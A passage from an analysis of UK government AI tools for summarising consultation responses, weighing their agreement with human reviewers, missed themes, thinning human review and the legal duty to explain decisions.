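| **Water industry** | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| **Disability benefits** | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The tool seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other, but the comparison favours the tool. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers the benefits consultation, reviewers saw the tool's themes and then corrected them. Two people who edit the same draft will usually stay closer to the draft than to each other, unless they make the same corrections.

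The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests that a tool's score could depend on whether the people it is compared with have seen its output. CAT scored 0.75 against people who had not seen its output and 0.93 against people who had corrected it. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output may not explain the whole difference. *Consult*, a transparency record from the science ministry (DSIT), describes a small early test of a similar tool, also called Consult. The tool matched a senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, while two human advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time.

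For the water consultation, the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. If agreement means choosing identical themes, the tool matched both groups in at most 55% of cases and exactly one in at most 45%, so its average agreement with a single group was between about 60% and 69%. This is still better than 55%, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 83% and 55%.

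The evaluations also provide some evidence in the tool's favor. In the benefits consultation, reviewers changed the tool's themes at nearly the same rate for disabled people (27.0%) and non-disabled people (27.6%). In the Scottish consultation, *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) found that themes moved by only about one place in the rankings on average. But in the one ranking published in full, the tool and the reviewers put different themes first.

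Missing themes are a more serious problem. The Scottish reviewers marked 793 answers as raising a theme that wasn't on the list, while the tool marked only 47. Some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, and the reviewers later thought that a longer list the tool had drafted covered most of the missing themes. But a minister who saw only the final counts would not have known which themes were lost when the list was shortened.

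#### Who reads the responses

DSIT says Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, though people can complain to the department that ran the consultation. Yet the UK government credits the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. A summary can influence a decision without making it, so people have good reason to want a correction if it omits their main point.

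The government's commitment to human review may also weaken. The UK government promised when it published the Scottish evaluation that officials would always review the themes and how the tool sorted responses into them. The Scottish reviewers said they would rather not check every response once they had more confidence in the tool. The Department for Transport now suggests making formal review of its own tool's sorting optional. For the water consultation, experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400 of the more than 50,000 responses in that time.

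The Independent Water Commission also treated some respondents differently. Its policy experts individually analysed long submissions from organisations such as water companies, regulators and charities, but used Consult to help find the themes in answers to its questionnaire. This was reasonable, because a count of themes would lose most of the evidence in a technical submission, but it would also lose most of the detail in a swimmer's account of falling ill after a spill.

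### Trust and the duty to explain

The British public seems cautious about AI in government. The Department for Transport cites a 2024 survey by the Office for National Statistics in which 30% of people agreed they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. The department's own research in 2023 found people receptive to a narrower use, analysing consultations. Surveys like these can show whether people will accept a tool, but they can't establish its legitimacy, because the government owes its reasons to even a small minority who don't trust the tool.

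The law already requires some explanation and review. British courts expect public bodies to conscientiously take consultation responses into account, a principle the Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that all responses are properly read and considered.

The rules are stricter for automated decisions about individuals. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people can contest a significant decision that was made about them without meaningful human involvement, and can ask for a person to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, calling an AI evaluator's output "advice" might not exempt a government that nearly always follows it.

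These protections cover decisions about particular people, so they may not help those affected by a verdict on a whole policy. If an automated system refused a family a housing voucher, the family could ask for a human review. If the government abolished the voucher programme because an AI evaluator had judged it a failure, the family would also go without a voucher, but would probably have no individual right to an explanation of the verdict.
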